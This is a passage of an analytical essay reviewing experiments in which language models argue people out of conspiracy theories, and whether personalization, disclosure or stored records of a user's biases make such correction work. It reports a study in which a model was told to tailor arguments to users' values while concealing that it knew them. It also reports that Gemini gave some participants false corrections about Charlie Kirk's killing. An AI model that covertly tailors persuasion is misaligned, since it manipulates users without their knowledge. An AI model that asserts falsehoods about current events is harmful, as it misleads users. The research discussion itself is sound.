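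After the conversation, 27.4% of the debunking group rated their theory below 50, the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. So for every 100 believers who talked to the model about their theory, about 25 more fell below the midpoint than would have otherwise, and about 73 stayed at or above it.

How much a drop in belief from 82 to 65 matters depends on what the belief leads to. The person is less wrong than before, which is worth something if accuracy matters for its own sake. But a parent who was refusing a vaccine at 82 may well still refuse it at 65.

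The results are also relevant to Ahlstrom-Vij's requirement that interference leave everyone with better beliefs. The researchers looked for kinds of people the conversation had failed to persuade, using a statistical method that predicts the effect for each combination of traits, such as age, trust in AI and strength of belief. The predicted falls in belief ranged from 6.6 to 20.5 points, and were at least 6.7 points even for people with minimal trust in AI. This is encouraging, but the predictions are averages for groups, and some individuals may have held their belief more firmly afterwards.

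*Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) covers visitors to the study's public website, DebunkBot, who finished a conversation and shared their data. Of these, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. There was no control group, so some of those who became more certain may have done so for reasons unrelated to the argument. Others were probably joking, since one of the theories visitors defended was that birds aren't real. Still, a company could not promise that its assistant would improve every user's beliefs. Ahlstrom-Vij asks only that this be very likely, but showing that would take evidence about individuals, and almost all the evidence so far is about averages.

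### Theories about events still unfolding

A language model can draw on many existing rebuttals to a decades-old conspiracy theory, but there may be none in the days after a shocking event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the method still works that early. One experiment took place in July 2024, just after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally, and another in September 2025, about a week after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

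The first study had 472 participants who held conspiratorial views about the event, and the second had 1,042. In each, half were assigned to talk to a version of Google's Gemini instructed to argue against their theory using evidence. A quarter read a fact sheet with 15 points and citations to mainstream news organizations, and the rest debated cats and dogs with the model.

Belief fell by 7.0 points more after the debunking conversation than after the unrelated one in the Trump experiment, and by 7.5 points more in the Kirk experiment. The fact sheet reduced belief by only about one point in each. The fact sheet is a better comparison than most, since people can read an article instead of talking to a chatbot. But the conversation also took more time and attention, so the gap does not show that tailored answers caused the larger drop.

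The effect was about half the size of the 2024 effect, and there are several possible reasons. The model had less evidence to work with, especially about Trump's shooter, who left no manifesto. In those conversations, it relied more on asking questions and urging caution about what was unknown. The analysis also included some people whose answers an AI classifier had marked only as "maybe" conspiratorial, and people who start nearer the middle of the scale have less belief to lose.

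A model arguing about recent news can also make errors that the 2024 fact-check would not have caught. In 34 conversations, Gemini wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered. Excluding those conversations does not change the immediate results much, but the people in them received a false correction. An assistant that disputes its user's views on current events would run the same risk unless it checked the news first.

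In the Trump experiment, 32 people dropped out of the debunking conversation, compared with three from the unrelated conversation and none from the fact sheet group. The researchers counted the dropouts as unchanged, a fair way to avoid overstating the effect. Some may have run out of patience with a long conversation, but people who find an argument irritating are also likely to leave first.

The evidence of spillover to other conspiracy theories is weaker in the Kirk study than in the 2024 study. In the 2024 study's follow-up, two months later and after a second attempt on Trump's life, the debunking group had roughly half the odds of the other participants of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about the second attempt. Only 270 of the original believers took part in that follow-up. The Kirk study's follow-up was planned in advance and included 872 people, who were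 surveyed after an attack on a church in Michigan. The debunking group was no less inclined than the others to believe conspiracy theories about the attack. It scored 3.3 points lower on other popular conspiracy theories, but the difference fell to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned.

### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

Theories about Jewish power are a harder test in another way, because they are centuries old and bound up with prejudice. For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 American adults in January 2025, all of whom endorsed at least one of six such theories. One group discussed their belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model instructed to debunk it. A second group talked to the same model about working from home. A third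 group only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no counterarguments.

The debunking conversation reduced belief by 13.1 points compared with the unrelated one, close to the 2024 results, and by 9.3 points compared with the bare statement. The second comparison makes it less likely that participants merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear, since the bare statement made the researchers' opinion at least as clear. But the bare statement apparently reduced belief by about 4 points without giving a reason, so some of the fall after the debunking conversation may also reflect embarrassment.

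Participants' reasons varied widely. Of the claims people made in support of the "Great Replacement", a theory that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians, 60% were each made by only one participant. The writer of a standard leaflet would have had to guess which claims to answer.

About a month later, 896 participants returned. By the researchers' main test, about half of the immediate effect remained. Average belief among those who had debated their theory had fallen from 82.3 to 67.4 straight after the conversation and was now 70.3, so most of that drop remained. The researchers attributed much of the lost effect to the control group, whose extreme ratings had drifted towards the middle on their own, as extreme ratings tend to do. The effect was still less durable than the 2024 result.

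The conversation made no significant difference to how favourably participants as a whole viewed Jews. But among the 266 who started with an unfavourable view, ratings rose by 7.3 points more than in the control group. If that result holds up, correcting a false belief about a group can reduce hostility towards it, which strengthens the argument from harm to others. However, the simplest comparison between the groups a month later showed no significant effect on these attitudes, and the conversation had less effect on the most antisemitic participants.

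The same method also reduced belief in election fraud among Republicans, according to *Dialogues on Democracy*, by Hopkins, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026).

### Vaccines and climate change

False beliefs about vaccines would be one of an assistant's best reasons to interrupt, but there is less evidence on them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) includes scepticism about vaccines and climate change among the views that conversations with AI have addressed, though its own experiments show that AI can also argue people into conspiracy theories. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* extends the debunking result to health, and its full title adds that the chatbots succeed despite being perceived as AI.

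The clearest result for a health topic is still the 11.8-point fall in belief in theories about Covid-19 in the 2024 experiments. Participants chose their own theories, which could be about the origin of the virus or about vaccines, and all of them had been willing to call a theory credible in a survey. A father who half believes something he read about his daughter's measles jab may be easier to persuade, or he may listen less because he has more at stake.

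In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had American adults use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change. People found the claims and ChatGPT's answers more credible if they already accepted the scientific consensus, paid attention to climate change, were familiar with ChatGPT or were younger. After controlling for such differences, Wang found that answers that appealed to authorities were associated with slightly less extreme attitudes to climate change.

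Wang measured credibility and did not compare participants' beliefs with those of a control group, so the study cannot show how far ChatGPT would change a climate sceptic's mind. But if, as the result suggests, the people who trust an AI's answer on climate change are mostly those who already agree with it, an assistant will be least convincing to the users it is most meant to correct. The 2024 experiments are somewhat reassuring, because even people who distrusted AI changed their minds to some extent. However, the model in those experiments was used to persuade people, whereas Wang's participants used ChatGPT to check claims, which is closer to how people ordinarily use an assistant.

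### Comparison with methods that don't use AI

A meta-analysis by the psychologist Lukasz Stasielowicz combined 56 samples totaling 27,996 participants (Dolan, 2026, *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*). The average intervention reduced conspiracy beliefs by 0.16 standard deviations, a small effect. Some interventions worked well, and a few seemed to make people more conspiratorial.

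The debunking dialogues look far better on the same kind of scale, which divides the fall in points by how widely people's ratings vary:

| Belief discussed | Fall against an unrelated conversation, in points | Standardized effect |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of the participant's choice, first 2024 experiment | 16.8 | 1.15 |
| Theory of the participant's choice, second 2024 experiment | 12.3 | 0.79 |
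| Antisemitic theories | 13.1 | 0.64 |
| Attempt on Trump's life | 7.0 | 0.38 |
| Killing of Charlie Kirk | 7.5 | 0.37 |

The standardized effects don't show that talking to an AI works seven times as well as anything else, because they depend partly on how much participants' ratings varied. The antisemitism study had a larger fall in points than the second 2024 experiment but a smaller standardized effect, because its participants' ratings varied more. Everyone in the 2024 experiments started in the upper half of the scale, which limited the variation to about 15 points. If the ratings had varied by 30 points, as they might in a sample that included sceptics, a fall of 16.8 points would have been a standardized effect of 0.56.

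Many earlier researchers showed arguments against one theory to everyone who had signed up, including people who already doubted it. Someone who rates their belief in a theory at 10 cannot drop by 17 points. Stasielowicz found somewhat larger effects where people's initial belief was moderate or high.

He also found that interventions worked better when they checked specific claims, such as dates and numbers, and when they addressed the same belief the researchers later measured. Ridicule and general lessons in scepticism worked less well. A debunking dialogue checks specific claims about the belief being measured, so part of its advantage may come from applying known methods thoroughly. Researchers have since begun to test whether the facts alone explain why the dialogues work, including in a follow-up experiment titled *Just the facts*.

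People can also deliver evidence thoroughly without a chatbot. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) describes an intensive training course, tested just before the 2024 election, that gave people a large amount of politically balanced evidence and kept them engaged with it. The course changed beliefs that brief corrections had failed to shift. AI's main practical advantage may be that it can do this in eight minutes, on any topic, for any user.

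### Paid volunteers, sliders and behaviour

Getting people to take part is harder outside an experiment. Most participants in these studies were Americans who take surveys for money, and leaving early could cost them their payment. Costello, Pennycook and Rand think it unlikely that many entrenched believers would seek out a debunking chatbot. Data from the DebunkBot website support this view. The site had more than 30,000 visitors in its first few months, but most did not finish a conversation. Among those who did and who shared their data, 68% leaned Democratic, and people with doctorates outnumbered those whose education ended at high school. A third of those who finished withheld their data, and they may well have been more suspicious than those who shared it.

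A personal assistant would not have this problem, because its users are already talking to it. It could reach people who would never visit a website called DebunkBot. This makes unsolicited correction attractive in practice, but the experiments did not test it. Their participants had come to answer questions about their beliefs, whereas the father in the vaccine example only wanted to write a letter to his child's school, and he can close the window if the assistant starts discussing immunology.

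The experiments also measured belief by asking people to place a number on a scale. Someone could easily lower their answer from 90 to 70 out of politeness to the chatbot, or because they had no reply to eight minutes of detailed argument. Politeness probably isn't the whole explanation, since the effects lasted two months and few people would still be deferring to a chatbot by then. But people who report a lower number may still repeat the same claims in conversation.

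There is little evidence on whether these conversations change what people do. In the second 2024 experiment, people in the debunking group said they were more likely to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and more willing to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their intentions to join a protest in support of the theory did not fall significantly, but few had planned to protest in the first place. Similarly, the conversations about Kirk's killing had no effect on support for political violence, which was already low.

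All of these are also survey answers. None of these experiments recorded whether people actually unfollowed anyone or whether a parent who had doubted a vaccine later booked an appointment.

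## Whether the persuasion comes from evidence or from knowledge of the person

An AI can tailor an argument to a person by answering the evidence she has just given for her belief, which requires only reading her message. It can also tailor the argument to a profile of her traits, values or weaknesses. In the debunking conversations, the AI answered the evidence people gave, while a personalized debiasing assistant would also use a profile.

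If most of the effect comes from answering the reasons a person gives, an assistant can correct a stranger's false belief about as well as one held by someone whose chats it has stored for two years. Turner's objection to being singled out would then be easy to meet, because the developer could leave out the profile. But if a profile makes correction much more effective, people who refuse to be profiled will keep some false beliefs they could have lost.

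### Which parts of the conversation matter

Costello, Pennycook and Rand could not tell from their 2024 experiments why the conversations had worked. The facts may have done it, but participants may also have deferred to a machine that seemed neutral, warmed to a polite partner or given in to the sheer length of its replies. For *Just the facts* (2026), they varied such features one at a time. In the first of two experiments, 1,290 American adults each described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then talked to GPT-4. The researchers randomly assigned them to eight versions of the procedure:

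| Version | Average fall in belief, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, close to the 2024 procedure | 10.9 | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| AI instructed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | 7.9 to 15.3 |
| AI instructed to be brief | 13.8 | 9.6 to 18.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 | 8.0 to 15.7 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 | 5.7 to 12.5 |
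| Participants' own evidence left out of the statement they rated | 13.3 | 9.7 to 16.9 |
| Belief rated before participants listed their evidence | 10.3 | 6.8 to 13.8 |
| AI instructed to use no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | 1.4 to 6.3 |

All the versions with evidence had similar effects. The model told only to inform made far fewer attempts at rapport than the baseline model and did just as well. The brief one wrote about half as many words (588 per conversation instead of 1,226) but made only a third fewer factual claims. The statement that participants rated often included their own evidence, so a lower rating could have meant only that they now thought this evidence was bad. The two changes to the measurement addressed this, and belief fell at least as much when the statement left the evidence out.

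In the version without evidence, the model still said that the theory was false, but it had to persuade people without facts or counterarguments. It used analogies and emotional appeals instead, such as asking people to think of the victims and first responders of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Part of the 3.8-point fall in belief may have been unrelated to the model's arguments, since in the second experiment belief fell by 1.4 points among people who had talked about something else.

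"Facts" is a loose label here, because the instruction removed sources, precise figures and logical argument together. Still, the transcripts fit the same explanation. Belief fell further when the model's first message contained more rebuttal or cited more sources, whereas rapport and stories made no clear difference. Participants whose belief had fallen mostly credited facts and logic that addressed their own claims. Those whose belief had not changed complained that the replies were shallow, lacking in evidence or biased.

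The second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, tested whether people needed a conversation. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation and by 11.8 after a single message that answered the participant's stated reasons. Measured against the unrelated conversation, the message had about 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a credible interval of 58% to 101%. This is useful for an assistant that interrupts, because the father writing to his child's school might read one paragraph about the measles vaccine before the draft but is unlikely to sit through three rounds of debate.

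Both experiments could have missed fairly large differences. In the first, a version had an 80% chance of showing a significant difference from the baseline only if its effect differed by 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect. In the second, the single message had the same chance only if its effect was about 4.6 points smaller. The researchers estimate a probability of at least 97% that each version with evidence kept at least half of the baseline effect, but something like rapport could still account for a quarter of it.

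A more important limit is that every version with evidence answered the participant's own claims, as did the single message. *Just the facts* therefore shows that evidence matters, but not that it has to be tailored to each person. Costello and colleagues came closest to testing this when they compared a fact sheet with conversations after the attempt on Donald Trump's life and the killing of Charlie Kirk. The conversations did better but also took longer. But if one tailored message can achieve most of the effect of a conversation, the extra time probably explains only part of the gap.

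Tailoring may mainly be an efficient way to find the facts that matter to someone. Presenting many facts is another way, and it worked in the course described in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity*. But an assistant has only a paragraph or two before its user loses patience, so it has more reason than a course to be selective.

### Who changes their mind

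Costello, Pennycook and Rand pooled three experiments with 2,594 people and found that the conversation lowered belief by about 2.1 points more for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. Even among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, it lowered belief by 10.7 points compared with the control group. A familiar assistant may therefore have a small advantage over an unfamiliar one, whether or not it keeps records.

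The first 2024 experiment also measured actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to revise beliefs in response to evidence. This is about as close as the debunking research comes to measuring the bias most relevant to a debiasing assistant. About 12 days after their conversations, participants completed a questionnaire that asked, for example, whether what you believe matters more than the evidence against it. The conversation lowered belief by an extra 3.7 points for each standard deviation of open-mindedness. It still lowered belief by 12.2 points among people one standard deviation below average, although the model had no information about their scores.

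People who had just changed their minds may have described themselves as more open-minded afterwards. This seems unlikely to explain much, since average open-mindedness scores were about the same in the debunking and control groups. The result suggests that an assistant can make progress with people who resist evidence just by giving them better evidence.

The conversations also weakened beliefs that people share with friends and family. In the second experiment, among the quarter of participants who most often heard agreement from people close to them, the conversation lowered belief by 7.3 points compared with the control group. Marshall may still be right that people hold some beliefs partly out of loyalty, but an AI can evidently weaken such beliefs without knowing about those loyalties. It therefore doesn't have to choose between mentioning those loyalties and secretly trying to influence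 them.

### Disclosing the aim

In the 2024 experiments, the researchers had presented the AI as neutral. In *Just the facts*, warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. The best estimate is that the warning reduced the effect by 1.8 points, with a credible interval from a 6.1-point reduction to a 2.5-point increase. Disclosure could therefore not weaken the effect at all, or could halve it in the worst case. A developer might worry that an honest introduction would put people on guard, but there is no good evidence that hiding the aim helps.

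Disclosure also seems to give people little protection. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, showed people political advertisements that matched their personality, sometimes with a pop-up warning of the match. Across three studies, the warnings did not remove the matched advertisements' advantage. A person who knows that a message is tailored to her still has to judge it, and that knowledge doesn't tell her which parts to discount. Disclosure does let her object or end the conversation, but an assistant that seeks her consent has to give her that chance anyway.

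### Whether people defer to a machine

If people changed their minds because they thought a computer must be objective, the content of the arguments would matter less than it seems to. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 Americans. They told some participants they would talk to an AI and others that they would talk to an expert, and varied whether the partner wrote in a human-like style. Everyone actually talked to GPT-4o, which argued against their belief for two rounds.

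Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and belief in other claims that experts reject, such as pseudoscience, fell by about 5. When people in the "expert" group described the conversation afterwards, 45% clearly took their partner for a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. Boissin and colleagues conclude that a human expert with the same facts and calm manner would do equally well, though few people could produce those facts on demand.

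The source can still matter when people distrust it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who had reason to think a model was politically biased found it less persuasive than others did, by 0.31 standard deviations in the stronger of two versions. They were also less willing to have AI challenge their opinions again. So the evidence accounts for most of the persuasion as long as the listener has no reason to dismiss the source.

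### Adding a person's values

*Dialogues on Democracy*, the study of Republicans who believed in election fraud, comes closest to testing what a profile adds to a good answer. One version of GPT-4 Turbo received each participant's claim about the 2020 election, their confidence in it and their reasons. A second version also received a summary of what the participant had written about their values, and was instructed to fit its arguments to those values without making it obvious that it knew them. A third group of participants heard from a model that called the claim false but could not use evidence or reasons to argue against it.

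In the first experiment, compared with the bare denial, the version with information alone left belief that fraud had changed the result 3.7 points lower, and the version with values left it 2.4 points lower. The difference between the two versions was not significant, and it favoured leaving the values out. The same was true of participants' confidence in the claim they had put in their own words, with a gap of 2.0 points. Given the standard errors, knowing someone's values is unlikely to have improved the correction by more than about a point.

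Hopkins and her co-authors count both versions as effective, but the values version's lead over the bare denial was no longer significant once they adjusted for the number of comparisons. All these effects are also small compared with those in *Just the facts*, so values might add more where the conversation itself works better. The values version is clearly worse morally, because it concealed the information it had about the person, and doing so brought no measurable gain.

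Human persuaders do not seem to gain much from such knowledge either. In 71% of the conversations led by humans in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones in which they relied mainly on facts. The persuaders chose their own approach, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that assigned one, but it fits the election results.

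### What a profile adds to an argument

Researchers have mostly tested whether profiles help change political opinions rather than false beliefs, and one early result seemed to show a large benefit. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 had instructions to use this information astutely.

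Salvi and colleagues compared each group with people who had debated a human who had no personal data about them. Debating GPT-4 with the data raised people's odds of agreeing more with their opponent by 81%. Debating GPT-4 without the data raised them by 22%, which could easily be chance. Human opponents did no better with the data than without it.

The original article also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal data than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). The corrected comparison gives a 49% increase in the odds, with a confidence interval from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase (P = 0.07), so personal data may have helped GPT-4 a great deal or not at all. GPT-4 with personal data was still more persuasive than a human opponent, but that finding doesn't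 show how much of the advantage came from the data.

Some other experiments find no clear benefit from tailoring messages to the individual. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that political messages GPT-4 wrote for individual users had no statistically significant advantage over untargeted ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with more than 1,800 people each, on immigration and on teachers' political views in the classroom. The messages moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points on average. Those GPT-4 had customized were not clearly better than a single generic message, although the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of 2 points.

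By far the largest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The researchers personalized the replies by putting information about the user in the model's instructions, training models on personalized conversations, or using a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that user. On average, personalization added 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method in any of the experiments added more than one point.

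Telling the model to supply facts and evidence helped more than personalization did. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Conversations with more checkable claims, true or false, tended to be more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. By that estimate, personalization had the same effect as one or two extra claims. Some approaches that target the person instead of the topic did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. One was moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values.

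Other studies do find that tailoring messages to a person makes them more persuasive. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology, and were willing to donate slightly more to politicians who used them. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also reports that political advertisements were more persuasive when AI had tailored them to people's personalities.

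*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested appeals for donations in two studies. Personalized messages raised more money than generic ones in only one study, while messages with the wrong personalization did worse than generic ones in both. An assistant that builds a wrong model of its user may therefore persuade her less than one that knows nothing about her.

### Why the results differ

These findings conflict less than they appear to. If the true benefit of a profile is about half a point, a study of 900 people will usually fail to detect it and will sometimes greatly overestimate it. Some of the favourable studies also measured how persuasive a message seemed, or how much people would donate. A message can appeal to people because it sounds like their own side, without changing what they believe.

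The design of the debates may also have made personal data unusually valuable. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room for evidence and may have made a well-chosen angle matter more. They also assigned participants a side to defend, so people were often making arguments they did not believe, and GPT-4 could not learn their real reasons from what they said. A user who tells her assistant why she distrusts a vaccine gives it much better information than her age and party would.

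In the simplest of Hackenburg and colleagues' three personalization methods, the model received the participant's initial opinion and their written explanation of it, which are stated reasons rather than a profile. The gain of under one point reflects only the benefit of knowing those reasons in advance, because the conversations averaged seven turns and people could explain themselves to the unpersonalized models too. It therefore doesn't show that answering stated reasons is ineffective, only that a model that can ask for them apparently loses little by starting without them. Political opinions may also depend less than conspiracy theories do on particular pieces of evidence that a model can check.

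Nobody has shown that knowledge of the person can't make an AI more persuasive. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) stress that they tested demographic attributes with one model and one kind of prompt, and that better methods might find an advantage. Larger experiments since then have made it less likely that demographics or political affiliation give a big advantage. But a debiasing assistant would use a different kind of information, its user's known biases.

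### What a record of someone's biases might add

No one seems to have tested whether a stored record of someone's biases makes correction work better. Demographics and values help a persuader guess which arguments will appeal to a person. A record of biases would describe how the person handles evidence, so it might suggest a different method instead of a more appealing argument. For example, if a user tends to skip evidence against her plans, the assistant could ask her to consider the opposite, as Lord and colleagues did. Such a record might be more useful than a list of her values, or it might lead the assistant to argue with her supposed habits instead of discussing the facts.

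The closest experiment on stored memory is *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study in which 992 people discussed relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. One version of the model received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a profile drawn from a long survey that included psychological traits such as need for cognition, and a third received neither. Most changes over the week, such as how close people felt to the AI, came from repeated use rather than personalization, though the personalized versions affected how people sought advice and shared information. But the experiment did not involve correcting anyone, relationship advice seldom has a correct answer, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone reasoned better.

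For many biases, the assistant may not need the record, because the problem is visible in the current message. If an investor writes that she can't sell her shares now because she has already lost $4,000 on them, the assistant can respond to the sunk cost error in what she wrote. The same goes for the missing costs in the restaurant case.

A record is more useful when each decision looks reasonable and the problem shows only across the series. Suppose a user has planned six projects with the assistant, and each took about twice as long as she expected. Her seventh estimate may still look sensible. The assistant could use its record to find a tone or angle that works on her, but that kind of tailoring has added little in the experiments. Or it could show her the six estimates and results, which are evidence she can check about how long the seventh project will take. This is still personalized,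 and Turner might still find it intrusive, but it is much closer to answering her reasons than to exploiting her weaknesses.

The record could also help the assistant decide when to speak and to whom, which is what Sunstein hopes personalization will do. This could help even if the assistant's arguments were no more persuasive. The debunking experiments provide little evidence about this because the researchers chose the timing.

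Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same kind of evidence-based reply to their stated reasons and varying only what other information the assistant has. The first group's assistant would have none, the second group's would have a record of the user's past errors, and the third group's would have a stranger's record presented as the user's own. If the third group improved as much as the second, the accuracy of the record would not be helping. The study would also need to include people whose initial beliefs were correct, since an assistant that treats a user as biased may argue her out of a true belief.

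## Whether an assistant can tell a bias from a value or a reasonable belief

A record of someone's biases is useful only if it is accurate. A person's behavior reflects her values, beliefs and errors together, and an assistant has to infer each of them from that behavior. The woman with the restaurant plan asks for help writing the case for it and doesn't mention costs. She might send this same message because she is neglecting the evidence against the plan, because she cares more about helping her friend than about the money, or because she has already gone through the friend's accounts and sees no need to say so.

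### What behaviour cannot show

More messages would not necessarily settle it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's goals from her irrationality, however much of it an observer sees. They describe a person in two parts. A reward function, R, scores how much she values each action in each situation. A planner, p, turns those values into behaviour, and contains all her good sense and all her biases. Together they produce her policy, π, which is what she would do in every possible situation:

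p(R) = π

An observer sees how a person behaves and wants to know her values. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows exactly what she would do in every situation, so there is nothing left to learn by watching. Even then, her values could be anything, because for any set of values there is some planner, meaning a way of turning values into actions, that produces the same behaviour. One such planner ignores her values and always produces that behaviour.

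When too many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can state an explanation, and this doesn't solve the problem. Some absurd accounts of the woman are about as short as any account can be:

- She wants nothing in particular and just does what she does.
- She wants exactly what she does at every moment, and never makes a mistake.
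- She wants the opposite of what she does, and always gets it wrong.

Each of these explanations needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra instructions. A sensible explanation, in which she wants a good return but tends to overlook bad news, also has to specify how strong that tendency is and when it operates, so it is probably longer. The paper argues that it is longer but does not prove it. Choosing the simplest explanation also cannot distinguish a woman who wants to keep her savings and mostly succeeds from one who wants to lose them and mostly fails. Further evidence cannot distinguish them either. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that two explanations that make identical predictions keep the same relative probability whatever happens.

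The paper's poker example is less absurd. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob is betting confidently. She calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare cards. She may want the money and think she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think his confidence means he holds the one hand that beats hers. Calling is sensible in both cases, even though her goals are opposite.

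In practice, we could learn more about Alice by watching her play when she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but add that we would rely on many assumptions about what people are like. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what it is reasonable to want and do, and we cannot learn them from observation alone. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

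The theorem is therefore less damaging than it first appears, since nobody will build an assistant that assumes its user wants to be poor. The problem arises when sensible people disagree, as they might about whether the woman is being loyal or careless. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known gambling problem. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So a bias recorded in a user model partly reflects the opinions of whoever built the system.

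### Assumptions and questions that help

Economists and computer scientists have long tried to infer what people want and believe from their choices. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find in each that many combinations of goals and beliefs fit the same choices, even when people act rationally. Researchers therefore have to assume some of the goals or beliefs in advance.

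An observer who knows a person's goal can infer her beliefs from her choices. Professional tennis players presumably want to win, so researchers have used the direction of their serves to infer how they think each direction affects their chances. Observers can also infer goals from choices if they assume the person's beliefs are accurate. Seeing the same person in sufficiently different environments helps too, but only if she pursues her goals rationally, and an assistant looking for biases cannot assume that she does. Rawat and Rust warn that a model built on a wrong assumption can fit past behaviour perfectly and still get the person's values wrong.

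An assistant can identify a bias fairly safely when the task fixes the goal. Someone filling in a tax return wants the figures to be right, and someone asking whether a vaccine causes autism presumably wants the truth. The restaurant case is harder. If the assistant assumes the woman wants the highest return on her savings, it will count every act of loyalty as an error.

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) is more optimistic, and concludes that the values behind a choice can be inferred from the choice itself. But it relies on a model of how people choose, and it studies social motives in games with known payoffs, whereas the payoffs of a decision about a friend's restaurant aren't known.

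Inexperience is another possible explanation. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer the goals of someone who is still learning to pursue them. It presents methods that are guaranteed to work under some assumptions and shows that no such guarantee is possible under others. If the woman has never invested in a business before, she may have left out the costs because she doesn't know that investors ask about them, and the assistant would only need to mention them once.

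The assistant can also ask her whether she would still do this if she expected to lose the money, since her past behaviour may never show the answer. If she says yes, she is probably helping a friend, and a lecture on profit margins would be irrelevant. If she says no, she is treating the restaurant as an investment, and the missing costs matter by her own standard.

Her answer is still only evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and argue that people partly construct their preferences while answering. For example, patients think better of a treatment when told how many people survive it than when told how many die, even though the numbers are equivalent. The woman might likewise answer differently if the assistant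 called the investment "backing your friend" than if it called it "an unsecured loan". The assistant could ask both ways and see whether her answers agree.

Kanwal and Tran distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values, which can conflict. A user may want a good return and also want to be someone who helps her friends. If she really wants both, the assistant can't identify one as her real preference by asking her questions.

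### When a small change of mind is reasonable

Biased beliefs are no easier to identify. Suppose a user is 80% sure that a factory is polluting the river near her house, and a government report denies it. How far her confidence should fall depends on how reliable she thinks such reports are.

An 80% belief that the river is polluted means odds of 4 to 1. If she thinks the reports are right 90% of the time, whether or not there is pollution, then a denial is nine times as likely when the river is clean as when it is polluted. She should divide her odds by nine, which gives 4 to 9, or about 31%. If she thinks the reports are right only 55% of the time, a denial is only about 1.2 times as likely when the river is clean (0.55 ÷ 0.45), and her belief should fall only to about 77%.

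An assistant that treats the report as 90% reliable would expect her estimate to drop to 31%. When she stops at 77%, it may conclude that she ignores contrary evidence, although she has reasoned well from her own view of how reliable the source is. That view may be unreasonable, but it is better to discuss it than her character, because she and the assistant can look up how often earlier reports turned out to be right.

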